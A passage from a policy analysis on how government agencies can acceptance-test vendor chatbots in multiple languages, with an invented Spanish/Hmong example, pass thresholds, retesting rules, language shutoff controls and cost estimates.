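The vendor gets a separate practice set with an answer key, so that it knows what the agency expects. Keeping the real test questions secret is harder than M-25-22 implies, because a vendor that hosts the chatbot can read every question that reaches its servers. The agency can run the test on its own systems, as OMB suggests considering, or have the contract forbid the vendor to use the test questions for any purpose. If the chatbot fails, the agency should tell the vendor what kinds of errors the chatbot made and use new questions for the second attempt, so that the vendor can't pass by correcting only the answers that failed.

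Programme staff write the answer key in English. The agency, not the vendor, chooses two paid graders for each language, who mark what each answer conveys. Both grade the 60 special questions, then they split the other 300. Federal agencies can look for graders through existing translation contracts. GSA's *Translation and Interpretation Services Ordering Guide* (2025) explains how to use these contracts.

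A chatbot has to meet the limits in each language separately. In this invented example, the chatbot answers 262 of the 300 everyday questions correctly and completely in English.

| Part of the test | Limit | Spanish | Hmong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors in 300 everyday questions | At most 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Correct and complete answers to the same questions | At least 240, and no more than 15 below English | 251 | 214 |
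| Right help for 20 people in danger | All 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Needless refusals of 20 harmless questions | At most 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Invented answers to 20 unanswerable questions | At most 2 | 1 | 5 |

Refusing an everyday question counts as a miss but not as a severe error. The minimum of 240, or 80%, is close to what GOV.UK Chat's published figures imply for English if its refusals count as misses.

Spanish passes and Hmong fails. A contract with one limit for both languages could have accepted both. In Minnesota's 2023 figures there were about 16 Spanish conversations for every Hmong one, and at that ratio the combined rate of severe errors would be

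(16 × 0.67% + 1 × 3%) ÷ 17 ≈ 0.8%

which would meet a limit of 1%.

A rule that allows no severe errors would reject most good chatbots along with the bad ones, though the agency might prefer it. This table gives the chance that a chatbot passes a test of 300 random questions.

| True rate of severe errors | Passes if the limit is 0 | Passes if the limit is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 93% |
| 1% | 5% | 65% |
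| 2% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 2% |

A limit of three errors lets most good products through and stops nearly all of those that are wrong 3% of the time. About one in seven products that are wrong 2% of the time will still pass, so the agency needs to keep reading real answers after launch. No misses are allowed on the danger messages, because the vendor can usually fix a miss by changing the chatbot's instructions or adding an approved reply. A chatbot that handles all 20 correctly could still miss one such message in ten in use.

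**Retesting.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the model and keeps the old version running until the new one passes. When the instructions or documents change, staff repeat a short fixed set of questions. When the model changes, graders mark 100 new everyday questions and the 20 danger messages in each language, and allow at most one severe error in the 100. A chatbot that makes severe errors 3% of the time would pass this shorter test about 19% of the time, so the agency should repeat the full test every year. If the developer retires the old model, the vendor cannot go back to it, so the contract has to treat a failed retest as grounds for switching off the chatbot in that language.

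The contract lets the agency stop generated answers in Hmong within an hour, without giving a reason, while the English and Spanish services continue. This needs a technical control as well as a legal right, because a multilingual model will reply in Hmong to anyone who writes in it unless something prevents it. The system has to recognise Hmong and show a message, written in advance by a translator, with the phone number of a Hmong speaker. The vendor receives no fee for a language while it is off. The contract should also price each language separately and hold back part of each price until that language passes its test. In this case, the agency would pay for Spanish and launch it, but offer only approved answers and an interpreter in Hmong until a second test.

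### The argument over cost

Suppose labor costs $50 an hour. Staff spend ten minutes on the answer key for each of the 360 questions, bilingual writers spend five minutes on each Spanish or Hmong version, and graders spend six minutes on each answer. If 60 answers in each minority language are graded a second time, the whole test takes 240 hours and costs $12,000, or 2.4% of the roughly half a million dollars that New York's mayor cited as the cost of the MyCity chatbot.

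Vendors' recent complaints about federal AI contracts have mostly concerned burdens other than language testing. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's draft clause over open-source models and the rules on bias (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. GSA relaxed several terms, but the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, believes parts of the final version could still keep technology companies out of public-sector work (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). A test in every language would add to the work of bidding, and a small company might decide a state contract was no longer worth it.

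Separate prices reduce that risk, because a company with a good Spanish product can bid without promising one in Hmong. A specific test may also suit vendors better than a vague duty. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the requirement for "unbiased" AI unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted requirements that contractors can understand. With a specific test, a vendor knows that three severe errors are allowed, though it can still dispute whether a particular answer counts as one.

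A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model may say it cannot vouch for how well that model handles Hmong. OMB partly accepts this, noting that what a reseller can disclose depends on how much the developer cooperates. An acceptance test avoids the problem because it requires only the chatbot's answers. If no vendor can pass in Hmong, the agency learns this before citizens use the chatbot.

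Small agencies have the stronger complaint, because checking AI translations for accuracy takes staff that many agencies lack. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) notes that AI translation generally gets less accurate in specialised fields such as law and policy. In FedScoop's *How to use machine translation responsibly in government*, a former engineer in the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps expects differences in agencies' capacity to produce unequal results.

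Testing also costs the most per conversation in the languages with the fewest users. Writing and grading the test questions for one language costs $3,600. Spread over ten months of use at Minnesota's 2023 levels, that is about 50 cents per Spanish conversation and at least $8 per Hmong conversation. Three retests after model changes would add at least $1,800 in grading, bringing the Hmong total to at least $5,400. Passing all those Hmong conversations to a telephone interpreter would have cost at most $6,600. At that volume, a county could reasonably pay for the interpreter instead of testing and offering generated Hmong answers, but offering those answers untested would not be reasonable.

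Agencies that want generated answers in rare languages can share the work. SNAP's basic household rules are federal, so a question about a brother who cooks for himself has the same answer in Minnesota, Wisconsin and California, the three states with the most Hmong residents. If these states split the $12,000 equally, each would pay $4,000 and add questions on its own rules. M-25-22 required GSA to set up an online collection of purchasing tools and contract language. The collection could hold such material, but only federal executive agencies can use it.
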